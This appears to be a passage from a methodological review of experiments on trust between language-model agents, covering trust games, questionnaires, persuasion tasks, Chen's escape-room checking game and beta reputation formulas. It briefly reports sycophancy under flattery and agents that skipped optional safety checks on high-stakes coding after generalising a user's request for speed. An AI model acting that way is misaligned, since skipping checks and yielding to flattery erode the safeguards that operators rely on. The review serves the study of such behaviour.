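The expectation is close to what Gambetta meant by trust, but it leaves out the willingness to depend on a partner that Mayer and colleagues thought essential, because the model risks nothing by making a prediction. The prompt also asks the model to imagine being a behavioural economist studying an experiment, and then describes the standard trust game. GPT-4.1 may have matched the human results because it had learned them from published studies. If so, it forecasts human trustees well, but its predictions don't show how much it trusts another agent.

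Yan and colleagues tested the elicited prior by using it to predict how much GPT-4.1 would return as a trustee after one earlier exchange. The predictions had a correlation of 0.823 with GPT-4.1's choices, compared with 0.817 for predictions from the human prior and 0.794 for those from a prior that treated every share as equally likely. Most of the accuracy evidently comes from the rest of the statistical model, so the test provides little evidence about whether the method has found GPT-4.1's own prior.

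The results may also understate the spread of the prior. The chain reproduces the prior exactly if the model picks each answer at random from its updated beliefs. If the model reports the average of those beliefs instead, the chain settles around the right average but varies too little. In the invented example, the answers would then have a standard deviation of about 0.064, compared with 0.096 for the prior. Yan and colleagues asked for a single prediction and left the models' ordinary randomness switched on, so the models could have been doing either. The divergence compares whole distributions, so it may partly reflect how variably a model answers.

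They then used GPT-4.1 to predict how much trustors with different descriptions would get back. A trustor described as neither warm nor competent would get back 0.184 of the tripled money. Competence alone raised this only to 0.201, while warmth alone raised it to 0.345 and both together to 0.448. A trustor needs a third of the tripled money to break even, so only the warm trustors would have recovered what they sent. If the same pattern held in a team of coding agents, the others would treat an agent described as friendly better than one described only as a good coder.

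### Three measures of trust in one experiment

*Building and Measuring Trust Between Large Language Models* (Buyl, Fettach and colleagues, 2025) tests whether games, forecasts and questionnaires measure the same underlying trust. If they do, it matters little which one an experimenter uses. The researchers tried several ways of building trust and several ways of measuring it, using GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. In each conversation, the trustor and trustee were copies of the same model.

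Buyl and colleagues built trust in three ways. In generated rapport, the trustee and trustor made small talk for three turns each, with the trustee following one of eight sets of instructions, such as to use humour, offer compliments or ask questions. In the prewritten conversations, the experimenters gave the trustor one of six friendly scripts and presented it as the trustor's own earlier exchange. In the third method, they changed the trustor's system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, using one of five descriptions of the partner, for example as a long-time collaborator or a trusted confidant. They tested these five prompts both with and without generated rapport, bringing the total across all three methods to 24 set-ups.

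The questionnaire was an 18-question version of a scale that the psychologist John Rempel and colleagues developed for people in close relationships. It covers dependability, predictability and faith, here meaning confidence that the partner will remain supportive. The trustor answered on a seven-point scale. Some questions suit software badly, and a few are muddled. One combines "Does my behavior tend to be quite variable?" with a question about whether the trustor can always be sure what surprise will come next. Agreeing with the first part suggests that the partner is unpredictable, while agreeing with the second suggests the opposite, but the scoring counts agreement as a sign of distrust.

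For the investment measure, Buyl and colleagues wrote 12 prompts and used each with budgets of $10, $1,000 and $100,000, for a total of 36 prompts. Only two of the original 12 resemble the trust game, in which the partner can return up to two or five times the money. Two are gifts, so they measure generosity, as Cox's dictator game did. Three are loans at 10% interest, and five are games of cooperation.

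Two of those cooperation games require no trust. Each player puts money into a shared project, which doubles it or multiplies it by five, and the two players split the result equally. Whatever the partner does, each dollar invested returns $1 to the investor with doubling and $2.50 with the larger multiplier. A trustor therefore has no financial reason to hold back, even if it distrusts its partner.

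The models also had nothing to lose by their answers, so $100,000 differed from $10 only as a figure in the prompt. Still, before any trust-building, the average investment across the three models fell from 71% of the budget at $10 to 62% at $1,000 and 60% at $100,000.

The persuasion measure used 434 contentious yes-or-no questions, such as whether the moon has an atmosphere, and 1,225 questions about which of two political figures had done more good. Buyl and colleagues recorded the trustor's answer in a fresh conversation, then had another copy of the model write an argument for the opposite answer. They used the same text after every kind of trust-building. The trustor responded to the argument and then answered the question again, and a changed answer counted as a sign of trust.

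The table gives the average change in each measure, in percentage points, for each way of building trust. The averages come from the scores Buyl and colleagues published for the 24 set-ups, which combine the three models.

| Way of building trust | Set-ups | Reported faith | Investment at $1,000 | Changed answers, contentious questions | Changed answers, politicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated rapport | 8 | +10.5 | −2.9 | +17.1 | +7.8 |
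| Prewritten conversation | 6 | +8.8 | +4.5 | +13.0 | +4.0 |
| Trustor's system prompt | 5 | +3.3 | +10.0 | +11.9 | +8.5 |
| System prompt and rapport | 5 | +10.0 | −0.2 | +21.0 | +11.6 |

Rapport on unrelated topics made the models easier to persuade, even though the arguments were identical. All eight kinds of small talk, including those in which the trustee was instructed to be funny, sympathetic or complimentary, raised the rate of changed answers on contentious questions by similar amounts, between 15.5 and 18.1 points. The models also reported more faith in the trustee after a few friendly exchanges that gave no evidence of its reliability. Buyl and colleagues suspect sycophancy, the tendency of language models to tell people what they seem to want to hear. That is plausible because the trustee itself asked the questions, in the form "do you have faith that I will always be ready".

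### Whether a changed answer shows trust

Even without rapport, in the control condition, the models were persuaded to change their answers to contentious questions between 36% and 78% of the time, depending on the model. Weak opinions or a strong tendency to agree could explain such frequent changes, so they don't necessarily show trust.

The increase after rapport is harder to dismiss, but the extra text could have caused it without any increase in trust. Buyl and colleagues did not test a neutral conversation of the same length, for example about file formats, or measure how often an answer changes after rapport when nobody argues against it. They tested a system prompt that said only that the trustor was talking to another language model, and it raised the rate of changed answers by just over 1 point. So not every addition to the context has a large effect, but that prompt was a single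 sentence and the rapport was a six-message conversation.

Some of the system prompts come close to instructing the model to change its mind, so a model that does may be following the prompt. One described the trustor as "open to persuasion", and another described it as having a strong desire to grow from its partner's perspective. The second produced the largest increase of any system prompt used alone, 20 points on contentious questions.

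The six prewritten scripts give another reason for doubt. Three portray an established relationship, between podcast partners, gaming companions, or a therapist and client. With these scripts, changed answers on contentious questions rose by about 10 points on average. With the other three, which portray new acquaintances discussing their backgrounds, interests or current events, they rose by about 16. The gap was similar for the politicians, with effects of 1.6 and 6.4 points. If trust in the partner caused these effects, one would expect them to be larger for the established relationships.

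Another possible explanation is the wording of the scripts. In two of the conversations between new acquaintances, the earlier messages attributed to the trustor praise balanced views. A model that stays in character would then be more willing to concede that the other side has a point. Six scripts are too few to tell, but an experimenter could test this by removing that praise and keeping the friendly tone.

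Friendly wording also seems to have little effect in some other settings. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026) varied how politely agents spoke in social-deduction games, where players try to work out who is secretly working against them. Trust scores barely changed, and no effect on votes remained after correcting for the number of tests. Unlike the trustors in the rapport experiment, agents in these games have a reason to suspect flattery.

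### What the correlations between measures show

Buyl and colleagues ranked the 24 set-ups by their effect on each measure and calculated the correlations between the rankings. The correlation was 0.88 between the two persuasion tasks, 0.34 to 0.64 among the three parts of the questionnaire, and 0.18 to 0.52 among the three investment budgets. Correlations between different types of measure were mostly weak and often negative, the lowest being −0.54, between reported faith and investment at the $1,000 budget. The researchers conclude that asking language models about their trust in one another may be deceptive.

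The advice is sensible, but the correlations support a narrower claim. Each data point is a way of building trust, not an agent, so a negative correlation means that the set-ups that raised reported faith the most tended to raise investment the least. It does not mean that agents that report more faith invest less. Similarly, if the drugs that are best at reducing fever were worst at relieving pain, that would not show whether patients with a high fever are in less pain.

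The overall correlation of −0.54 arises largely because small talk and system prompts affect a model differently. As the table shows, small talk raised reported faith by 10.5 points and slightly reduced investment at $1,000, whereas system prompts alone raised faith by only 3.3 points and investment by 10. Among set-ups of the same kind, the correlation is between about −0.4 and 0, though these figures are very rough because each group has only five to eight set-ups.

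The correlation of −0.54 is also the most extreme of 21 correlations between measures of different types. Taken alone, a correlation of this size over 24 set-ups has a p-value of about 0.006. A simple correction for testing 21 correlations raises this to about 0.14, which is not strong evidence that the true correlation is negative. Reported faith's correlation with investment was only −0.12 at $10 and −0.06 at $100,000. The safer conclusion is that the different types of measure are largely unrelated.

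Averaging the models may hide what each one did. GPT-4o reported much more faith after rapport-building but hardly changed its investments. Gemini invested more after most kinds of trust-building. DeepSeek's questionnaire answers barely changed, yet at the larger budgets it invested less after rapport-building.

Testing whether agents that report more trust also act on it requires comparing agents. Edward Glaeser and colleagues did this with people in *Measuring Trust* (2000), where the same participants answered survey questions and played a version of the trust game. The usual questions about trusting other people predicted how trustworthy participants were much better than how much they trusted. Someone who says that most people can be trusted may be describing their own conduct. People, like language models, can therefore show a gap between the trust they report and what they risk, although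 the reasons may differ.

Studies comparing language models' self-reports with their behaviour have so far looked at traits other than trust. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, gave 25 models a questionnaire about habits typical of language models, such as refusing too readily, and had 151 people rate samples of the models' behaviour. The average correlation between the questionnaire and the ratings was 0.09, and the 95% confidence interval included zero. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) found an average gap of 22.7 percentage points between what models reported about themselves and how they behaved in concrete scenarios. Given these results, models' answers to a trust questionnaire would probably differ from their behaviour too, but the results can't be used to estimate by how much.

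Buyl and colleagues collected all their data in July 2025, and there appears to be no published replication on models released in 2026. The closest recent evidence comes from Kumar and colleagues, who gave their trained models both a six-question trust scale and the trust game. The copy of Qwen3-32B trained on exploitative users scored lower on the scale than the copies trained on other documents, but it sent more money than the original model when it had no record of the partner. The equivalent copy of OLMo sent an unfamiliar person $1.1, less than the $2.3 its original model sent. A low questionnaire score went with larger transfers in one model and smaller ones in the other.

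## Paying to check a partner's work as a measure of trust

The money an agent sends in a trust game partly reflects its generosity, and an agent gives up nothing by answering a questionnaire. Chen's experiment, published in June 2026, instead measures how often agents pay to check the work of a partner whose reliability the experimenter controls. Chen tested six models: Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. A month earlier, she had posted a preprint, "Trust under fire", about how language-model agents build, lose and recover trust when they coordinate under high stakes. Because she wrote both papers, the second does not independently replicate the first.

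### One round of the escape-room game

Four agents, A, B, C and D, must escape from a locked room using a four-part password. Each part is the answer to a simple arithmetic puzzle, and each agent knows one puzzle and its answer. The model under test plays A, B and C, while D follows a script that determines the games in which it gives a wrong answer.

The agents do not see one another's answers. For each puzzle they see a public record, which Chen calls a capsule, listing the agents that endorse the answer inside it. Suppose A is unsure about D's answer. In each round A can do one of three things:

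- **Pass**, which costs nothing.
- **Verify** D's answer, by paying one of its four coins to see D's puzzle and solve it. If A reaches the same answer, its name joins D's on the capsule. If A reaches a different one, a second capsule appears, and every agent can see that puzzle 4 has two rival answers.
- **Volunteer** a password assembled from the capsules, choosing between them where a puzzle has more than one.

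A correct password frees all the surviving agents, and the volunteer gets nothing extra. A wrong password kills the volunteer. If nobody volunteers, the game kills one surviving agent at random. An agent that escapes scores the number of coins it has left, and an agent that dies or stays trapped scores zero.

The agents have to infer when D is wrong, either from a rival capsule, which points to a particular puzzle, or from the death of a volunteer, which shows only that some part of the password was wrong.

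### The two quantities

Chen compares each model, playing a series of games with a running summary of the earlier ones, with the memoryless baseline, which lacks the summary. She uses two quantities:

- **Change in checks** = checks per game with memory − checks per game without memory
- **Change in targeting** = share of checks aimed at D's puzzle with memory − the same share without memory

Chen takes a fall in the first quantity as a sign that trust has formed, and a rise in the second after D has failed as a sign that the agents blame D in particular.

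The number of checks is a total for A, B and C together, which is how Gemini 2.5 Flash could make 6.2 checks per game without memory when each agent has only four coins. If the three agents spread their checks evenly, a third would go to D, because D's puzzle is one of the three that each of them can check.

The share of checks that go to D can rise without any extra checking of D. Suppose a team without memory makes four checks, one of them on D, and a team with memory makes two, one of them on D. The share is 25% for the first team and 50% for the second, but both check D once. The second team just checks the others less, once instead of three times. The share and the number of checks are therefore hard to interpret separately.

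### How much trust the models formed

With a partner that was always right, Opus 4.6 made 4.9 checks per game without memory and 1.3 with it, a fall of 73%. GPT-5.1 went from 2.8 to 0.4, which is less than one check every two games across its three agents. Chen puts the fall at roughly 60% to 85% for these two models as well as Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell only slightly, from 6.2 to 5.7.

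Chen ran each model through only five series of games with the reliable partner. Games within a series depend on one another, so each series counts as one observation. She calculated confidence intervals with the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the series with replacement. Five series allow only 126 different samples, and intervals from so few observations tend to be too narrow. A fall as large as Opus's is unlikely to be due to chance, but its exact size is uncertain.

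The main text and the appendix differ on whether GPT-5.4-mini's fall in checks is statistically significant. In the appendix, the interval includes zero for both smaller models, and Chen concludes that GPT-5.4-mini, like Gemini 2.5 Flash, shows little or no trust.

The scores suggest instead that GPT-5.4-mini may have been fairly willing to rely on its teammates from the start. Its agents kept an average of 3.44 of their four coins when D was reliable, so the three together made at most about 1.7 checks per game. Sonnet, which Chen counts among the models that form trust, made 2.2. If a model already checks little without memory, its checking cannot fall much with memory, and a measure based on that change will record hardly any trust.

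### What happened after D failed

In the other conditions, each series lasted 11 games and D gave wrong answers in one to three of them. Chen ran ten series for each model and each pattern of failures. The table shows the results for the two Claude models, averaged over the games in which D was right.

| Games in which D was wrong | Opus: checks per game | Opus: share on D | Sonnet: checks per game | Sonnet: share on D |
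|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.33 | 0.123 | 2.20 | 0.240 |
| 1 | 2.11 | 0.246 | 2.19 | 0.247 |
| 1 and 2 | 2.23 | 0.527 | 2.13 | 0.573 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 2.59 | 0.594 | 2.15 | 0.448 |
| 4 and 5 | 2.51 | 0.274 | 2.87 | 0.388 |
| 1 and 5 | 2.27 | 0.368 | 2.11 | 0.237 |

One failure in the first game raised Opus's checking from 1.33 to 2.11 checks per game, still less than half its rate of 4.9 without memory. Chen found that after a single failure, GPT-5.1 and Sonnet also still checked less than their versions without memory. An agent can therefore have some trust in its team after a bad first game if a run of correct answers follows.

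Chen groups the models by which teammates they trusted less after D failed. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro aimed a larger share of their checks at D, and the confidence interval for this shift excludes zero for both models. Chen describes the two Claude models as becoming more careful with everyone, including teammates that had never made a mistake, and does not claim that either model targets D.

That description fits Opus after a single failure. Multiplying its total checks by the share on D suggests that its checks on D rose from about 0.2 to 0.5 per game, and its checks on the other agents from about 1.2 to 1.6. The description fits Sonnet less well, because Sonnet made as many checks after one failure as when D never failed. A short burst of checking right after the failure might not show up in an average over ten games, but any added caution did not last.

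After D failed in the first two games, both Claude models aimed more than half of their checks at D and checked the others less than they did in a team with no failures. So whether a model suspects one teammate or the whole team may depend on how often that teammate has failed, as well as on the model.

### Clustered failures and recovery

Chen reports that trust returns more slowly than it forms, and that failures close together prolong suspicion far more than the same number spread apart. The evidence for this clustering effect comes mainly from the Claude models. Opus directed 52.7% of its checks at D when D failed in games 1 and 2, compared with 36.8% when D failed in games 1 and 5. The difference was larger for Sonnet, at 57.3% compared with 23.7%.

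The timing of the games makes this comparison more convincing. The agents had nine games to recover after failures in games 1 and 2, but six after a failure in game 5. The longer recovery period should have lowered the early cluster's average share, yet that share was higher in both models.

Clustering the failures changed where the agents checked but hardly changed how many checks they made. Opus made 2.23 checks per game after the early cluster and 2.27 after the spread failures, while Sonnet made 2.13 and 2.11. These two comparisons give little support to the worry that an outage will leave an operator's agents wasting resources on checks.

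Chen also ran a cluster of failures in the middle of the series, in games 4 and 5. Opus's share on D was lower after this cluster (0.274) than after spread failures (0.368), although Chen writes in her appendix that both clusters kept the share well above its level after spread failures. Her description is true of Sonnet. Sonnet made 2.87 checks per game after the middle cluster, more than under any other pattern, so the result for the number of checks depends on which cluster is used.

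Part of the problem is that the averages include games played before both failures had happened. When D failed in games 4 and 5, three of the nine games in the average came before it had failed at all. When it failed in games 1 and 5, three of the nine came before the second failure. A rough correction is to assume that Opus behaved in those early games as it did with no failures in the first case and with one failure in the second. Its share on D in the last six games then comes to about 0.35 after the middle cluster and 0.43 after the spread failures, which is a smaller gap in the same direction.

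It would be fairer to compare the same number of games after the last failure in each pattern, and Chen has published the raw logs needed to do this. The comparison would also help test her finding that, for GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, a failure that breaks an established good record leaves more lasting suspicion. The Claude averages suggest the opposite, since failures in games 1 and 2 left a higher share on D than failures in games 4 and 5.

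Resting the clustering result on the Claude models is also difficult because the result is about targeting, and these are two of the models for which Chen found no reliable targeting effect. The pattern in their shares may be real, but with ten series per condition, the shares could vary a good deal by chance.

### Trust and payoffs

Chen argues that agents that learn to trust also do better, because they decide sooner. The first four columns of figures below combine all the games with failures. The last two give the average coins per agent, first with the reliable partner and then across the five patterns of failure.

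| Model | Checks per game | Volunteers per game | Deaths due to no volunteer | Survival | Score, reliable D | Score, failing D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 1.87 | 1.69 | 68% | 84.4% | 3.80 | 2.90 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.71 | 1.43 | 75% | 83.6% | 3.39 | 2.64 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.75 | 1.33 | 82% | 83.4% | 3.08 | 2.64 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 2.91 | 1.48 | 78% | 74.5% | 3.44 | 2.29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.31 | 1.52 | 83% | 74.0% | 3.79 | 2.18 |
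| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.61 | 0.86 | 99% | 43.8% | 0.86 | 0.91 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash checked three times as often as GPT-5.1 and volunteered half as often. Its caution helped it avoid wrong passwords, and only about 0.6% of its agents died from submitting one, compared with about 5% of GPT-5.1's. But about 56% of its agents died at random because nobody volunteered, compared with about 11% of GPT-5.1's.

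These two models support Chen's argument well, but the four models that fall between them support it much less. GPT-5.4-mini volunteered more often than either Claude model, and it scored higher than both with a reliable partner. When D failed, it did slightly better on average than Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had formed much more trust by Chen's measure. Without Gemini 2.5 Flash, the link between forming trust and scoring well is weak.

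A lack of volunteers is also not clear evidence of distrust. The volunteer takes all the risk and earns no more than its teammates, so each agent would prefer that another submit the password. Three agents that were confident in D could still wait for one another, and one of them would die. An experimenter could distinguish this waiting from distrust by paying the volunteer a bonus and checking whether the deaths stop.

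The number of checks also depends partly on how long the game lasts. An agent can take only one action per round, so a team that will not volunteer has more rounds to check. Gemini 2.5 Flash may have delayed because it wanted to check, or checked because its team had not yet escaped. Counting checks per round would help separate these explanations, but it would not fully solve the problem, because an agent that submits unchecked answers in the first round shows trust by ending the game early.

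### Testing the measure against Chen's own criteria

Chen's four criteria for a measure of trust are that the trustor's choice puts something at stake, responds to the partner's history, is specific to that partner and does not merely reflect the trustor's skill. Her own measure meets them to different degrees.

Each check costs one coin, but the risk of not checking is less clear, because a wrong password kills only the volunteer. An agent that submits D's answer without checking it risks its life on D being right, while an agent that skips the check and passes avoids that risk and may be relying on a teammate to check or volunteer. The team's total combines these cases. A stricter measure would count how often volunteers submit D's answer without having checked it themselves.

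Behaviour certainly changes with history, but the memoryless baseline removes the record of A, B and C and anything the agents have learned about how to play, as well as D's history. After a few games, a summary might include the observations that teams escape when someone volunteers early and that waiting gets agents killed. An agent that read this would check less even if the summary contained nothing about D.

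Other experiments suggest this worry is realistic. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) tested whether notes from harmless earlier sessions changed how carefully agents worked on unrelated tasks. In one condition, a user doing a routine coding chore asked the agent to prioritise speed. The agent wrote itself a note, which the experimenters loaded into a new session with a high-stakes coding task, where an optional check would have revealed a problem. Sonnet 4.6, which Chen also tested, skipped the check in 72% of cases with such notes and almost never without notes.

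The notes contained no new evidence that the later task was safe, so memory alone can reduce checking for reasons unrelated to a partner's reliability. The comparison with Chen's game is inexact because Liang and colleagues had a user ask for speed, whereas Chen's agents would have had to learn to prefer speed from the game. But only 32 of the 575 notes that five models wrote after such requests tied the preference for speed to the original task. Agents that turn a single request into a standing rule might do the same with a lesson from an earlier game.

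Chen's failure conditions partly address this problem. They keep the summary in place and change D's record, so comparing a reliable D with a failing one does not depend on the memoryless baseline. Opus's rise from 1.33 to 2.11 checks after one failure is therefore better evidence of a response to history than its fall from 4.9 to 1.3. However, a failure can change the agents' strategy as well as their view of D, because a volunteer may have died. In the same comparison, one early failure hardly changes Sonnet's number of checks.

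The third criterion causes the most difficulty. A fall in total checks shows that the agents trust the whole team more, including A, B and C. These three know their own answers to easy puzzles, so they too build up a good record. Chen's second quantity is meant to avoid this by looking at D alone, but the targeting effect is reliable for only two of the six models. She replies that the trust of Opus and Sonnet shows up in their number of checks instead, but this means that the headline result for those two models measures trust in the team as a whole.

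An experimenter could test this more directly by replacing D with a newcomer halfway through a series and telling the agents, without changing the summary. If the agents trusted D in particular, they should start checking puzzle 4 again and check the other puzzles as often as before. If they had learned to trust the team, or simply to play quickly, their checking would change little.

The measure meets the fourth criterion best. The puzzles use one- and two-digit arithmetic, and each model is compared with itself, so differences in mathematical skill should matter little. An arithmetic error by the checker would create a rival capsule and cast doubt on a right answer, but such errors should be rare. Skill at using the summary could matter more. Chen describes knowing when to stop checking a proven partner as an ability that the more capable models have. A model that keeps checking as much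 as before may have failed to take in its partner's record, rather than distrusting the partner.

Chen's claims are narrower than these criticisms might suggest. She describes trust in her game only as "revealed restraint", limits her results to the six releases she tested, and treats differences between models as descriptive. She also acknowledges that a partner that reacted to its teammates might produce different behaviour from a scripted one. Chu and Huang add that such findings don't show whether agents that respond to evidence go on to make good decisions.

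### Testing trust before deployment

Chen proposes that, before releasing a model, developers measure how it trusts other agents. The test would need a way for the model to check a partner's work at a cost, a partner whose record the tester controls, and a version of the model without memory for comparison. It would measure how much less the model checks a reliable partner, how much more it checks after a failure, how much of the new suspicion is directed at the partner that failed, and how quickly trust returns. Chen suggests publishing the results in model cards, the documents that describe a model's abilities and limits, because readers cannot infer these results from scores on ability tests.

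The test is practical because it needs only ordinary access to a model and modest computing power, but its results may not carry over to real work. A model's behaviour with arithmetic puzzles and four coins may be a poor guide to how it would review code for a payment service. Before relying on such a test, a company would want to know whether models rank in the same order in a different game, or in the same game with different wording.

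Chen recommends that operators record which agents check which after deployment. A burst of failures, for example from a faulty software update, might leave agents checking too much after the fault is fixed, or checking components that never failed. Operators could see this directly in the logs. The advice is useful even if the clustering result turns out to be weak, because it relies on observing the operator's own agents rather than on a forecast from the game.

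Chen also argues that no way of trusting is best in every situation, so companies should match the model to the failures they expect. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 3.79 with a reliable partner but 1.92 when D failed in the first two games, while Sonnet scored 3.08 and 2.71. Choosing between those two models is a trade-off, though which one does better under failure depends on the pattern. When D failed in games 4 and 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 2.57 and Sonnet 2.40. But GPT-5.1 had the highest score in all six conditions, so someone choosing among all these models for this game would have no trade-off to make.

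She has even less evidence for her warning about small models. She suggests that a company that saves money by using smaller models may end up with wasted checks and slow decisions. Gemini 2.5 Flash fits this description, but GPT-5.4-mini, the only other small model, outscored both Claude models when its partner was reliable.

### The case against mandatory checking

Chen argues that a regulation requiring agents to check one another as much as possible could make a system less safe. Her example is Gemini 2.5 Flash, which checked constantly and died mostly from indecision. She limits the argument to settings where inaction is harmful, such as deadlines, races and incidents that get worse with time.

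The game heavily penalizes waiting, which can get a player killed. Suppose A has four coins, no teammate will volunteer this round, and a single check would settle A's only doubt. If A volunteers now and the password is right with probability q, its expected score is 4q. If A checks first, it has a 3/4 chance of surviving the round and can then escape with its three remaining coins, so its expected score is 2.25. Checking is better only when q is below about 0.56. If waiting carried no risk of death, checking first would give an expected score of 3 and would be better whenever q was below 0.75.

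The game also limits the harm from a wrong answer. A volunteer with a bad password loses its own life and coins, the same loss an agent suffers if the game kills it for waiting. In many real systems, a wrong answer does far more harm than a delay. A payment service can usually wait an hour for another test, while a bad patch could charge thousands of customers the wrong amount. Checking is therefore worthwhile in more cases in those systems than in the escape room.

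*Viva La Vida* (Xu, Zheng and Han, 2026) describes a system in which strict checking both failed and proved useful. Its agents searched for a proof of an open mathematical problem, with no outside program to confirm the result. Three models all had to approve a proof, and the system counted a technical error or an unreadable reply as a rejection. In 10 of 12 verification attempts, one of the three models failed in this way, so the system would have rejected even a correct proof, and it did not report the fault.

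This is close to the danger Chen describes, in which demanding more checks stops a system from ever reaching a decision. But when all three models worked, one approved three supposed solutions that another rejected. A system that relied only on the model that approved them would have announced three times that it had solved the problem. Delay was expensive, since three runs took 186 hours and cost $5,694, but agents did not die when a round ended without an answer.

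The same experiment shows why any measure of caution should treat technical faults separately. If the software records a pass both when an agent's connection fails and when the agent cannot decide, a poor connection could be mistaken for distrust. Chen reduced this risk by excluding runs that had error messages or an unusually high number of automatic passes.

*The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) links greater trust between agents to a higher risk that they will share too much information or grant one another too much authority. The agents in Chen's escape room hold no secrets and cannot give one another permissions, so their scores could not reflect either harm.

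The behaviour of Gemini 2.5 Flash is also an imperfect guide to how an agent would act under a checking rule, because the model was not required to check, or to decide once it had finished checking. A rule could require one independent check of every answer and then require an agent to submit the password. An experimenter could test whether this would help or harm by imposing the rule on all six models and varying the penalty for a round without a volunteer, from no penalty to the random killing in Chen's game.

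## How memory of past dealings changes trust

Chen's agents knew their teammates' past only from a running summary in words. A program can instead count a partner's successes and failures and compute an estimate from the totals. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, gave a rule for this that many later systems use. If a partner has succeeded r times and failed f times, then:

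expected reliability = (r + 1) / (r + f + 2)

One way to estimate trust from past dealings is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to a partner's record, then calculate the fraction of successes. A partner with no record gets 0.5, and one with seven successes and one failure gets 0.8. Because of the imaginary failure, a single good result cannot raise the estimate to 1.

The formula gives the average of a beta distribution, the kind of curve that Yan and colleagues used for models' expectations. The curve is narrower when there is more evidence. One success in two jobs and 100 successes in 200 jobs both give an average of 0.5, but the standard deviation is about 0.22 in the first case and 0.035 in the second.

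A half-satisfactory job can add 0.5 to each count, and an important job can add more than a trivial one. A coding agent could give help pages a low weight, so that many good ones do little to raise its estimate of a partner that now wants to change the payment code.

### Forgetting old evidence

Because a partner may change, Jøsang and Ismail multiply both counts by a forgetting factor between 0 and 1 before adding each new result. A factor of 1 keeps every result at full weight, and a factor of 0 keeps only the latest. With a factor of 0.8, a result from ten games ago has a weight of 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11.

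A smaller forgetting factor makes the estimate respond faster. *An analysis of the exponential decay principle in probabilistic trust models* (ElSalamouny, Krukow and Sassone, 2009) gives the example of a partner that succeeds five times and then fails once. The estimate is 0.75 without forgetting and just under 0.5 with a factor of 0.5. If the partner's reliability is constant, forgetting is a mistake because it discards good evidence.

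Forgetting also limits how sure an agent can become. With a factor of 0.8, the whole record never weighs more than five games, so the agent's trust stays below 6/7, or about 0.857, even if its partner never fails. In the earlier example, where L = 10, c = 1 and s = 3, relying became better than checking at 6/7, so an agent with those values would never stop checking a perfect partner. With a factor of 0.9, it would stop after seven successes in a row, and with no forgetting, it would stop after six.

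ElSalamouny and colleagues mention an earlier proposal to set the factor at 1 − 1/m, where m is roughly the number of dealings over which the partner's behaviour stays the same, so a factor of 0.8 corresponds to five dealings. The proposal included no method for estimating m, and an agent that works with another company's model will rarely know how often that model changes.

### Two failures together or apart

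Suppose a partner fails twice in 11 games, either in games 1 and 2 or in games 1 and 5. Without forgetting, the order makes no difference, so both records give a trust score of 10/13, or about 0.77.

With a factor of 0.8, the 11 games have a total weight of 4.57. If the failures are in games 1 and 2, they weigh 0.24 and the successes weigh 4.33, so the trust estimate is 5.33/6.57, or about 0.81. If the failures are in games 1 and 5, they weigh 0.37 because the second failure is more recent, and the estimate falls to 5.20/6.57, or about 0.79. Any factor between 0 and 1 gives slightly less trust when the failures are spread out.

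| Beta estimate | Failures in games 1 and 2 | Failures in games 1 and 5 |
|---|---|---|
| After game 11, no forgetting | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| After game 11, factor 0.8 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Average over the games the partner got right, no forgetting | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Average over the games the partner got right, factor 0.8 | 0.63 | 0.62 |

Chen reports the opposite order for the two Claude models, which aimed a larger share of their checks at D after the adjacent failures. She argues that an agent that only counted evidence would not do this.

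The conflict is smaller than it looks. Chen's shares are averages over all the games in which D was right, so they should be compared with an agent's average estimates at the start of those same games, which are in the last two rows of the table. In this comparison, the adjacent failures lead to less trust even without forgetting, because the agent starts with two failures and no successes, and a few very low estimates pull the average down. Simple counting therefore predicts the direction of Chen's result. It may not predict the size, since Sonnet's share of checks on D was more than twice as high after the adjacent failures, but there is no agreed way to convert an estimate into a share of checks.

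Chen's figures for games 9 to 11 are a better test because they leave out the early games. In these later games, Opus aimed 55% of its checks at D if D had failed in games 1 and 2, but only 39% if D had failed in games 4 and 5. A forgetting factor of 0.8 predicts more checks after the later failures, since it gives estimates after game 11 of 0.81 for the early failures and 0.78 for the later ones. GPT-5.1 (82% and 92%) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (21% and 43%) did check D more after the later failures, so the unexplained pattern occurs mainly in the Claude models.

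### Why adjacent failures might count for more

An agent might believe that its partner has changed. ElSalamouny and colleagues favour a model in which a partner switches between hidden states, each with its own success rate. If the partner mostly succeeds in one state and mostly fails in the other, two failures in a row suggest that it is now in the state where it mostly fails.

A hypothetical partner is right 95% of the time when it works normally and 20% of the time when it has a fault. It starts out normal with probability 0.9, and between games it has a 5% chance of switching from its current state to the other. By Bayes' rule, the chance that its next answer is right drops to 0.26 after failures in games 1 and 2, and to 0.53 after failures in games 1 and 5. After the adjacent failures, three successes raise the estimate from 0.26 to 0.85, whereas the beta rule without forgetting gives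 only 0.57 at the same point. By the end of game 11, the estimate is about 0.90 in both cases. A belief that the partner has hidden states could therefore explain a sharp reaction to adjacent failures, but not why Opus still aimed over half its checks at D in the last three games.

Chen suggests that the running summary is responsible. Two failures in a row may lead the model to write that D is unreliable, while two scattered failures seldom lead to such a firm statement. Once that is in the summary, the model may copy it into each new version even as D's good games accumulate. This would explain why the suspicion lasts, but Chen did not test it. An experimenter could replace the summary with a bare list of results and see whether the difference disappears.

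Another possibility is that two bad games in a row help the agents work out that D is at fault, since they have to infer when D is wrong. A single bad game followed by several good ones may leave them unsure. The beta rule assumes that the agent sees every result and knows whose it was, but Chen's agents did not have all this information.

### Longer memories and cooperation

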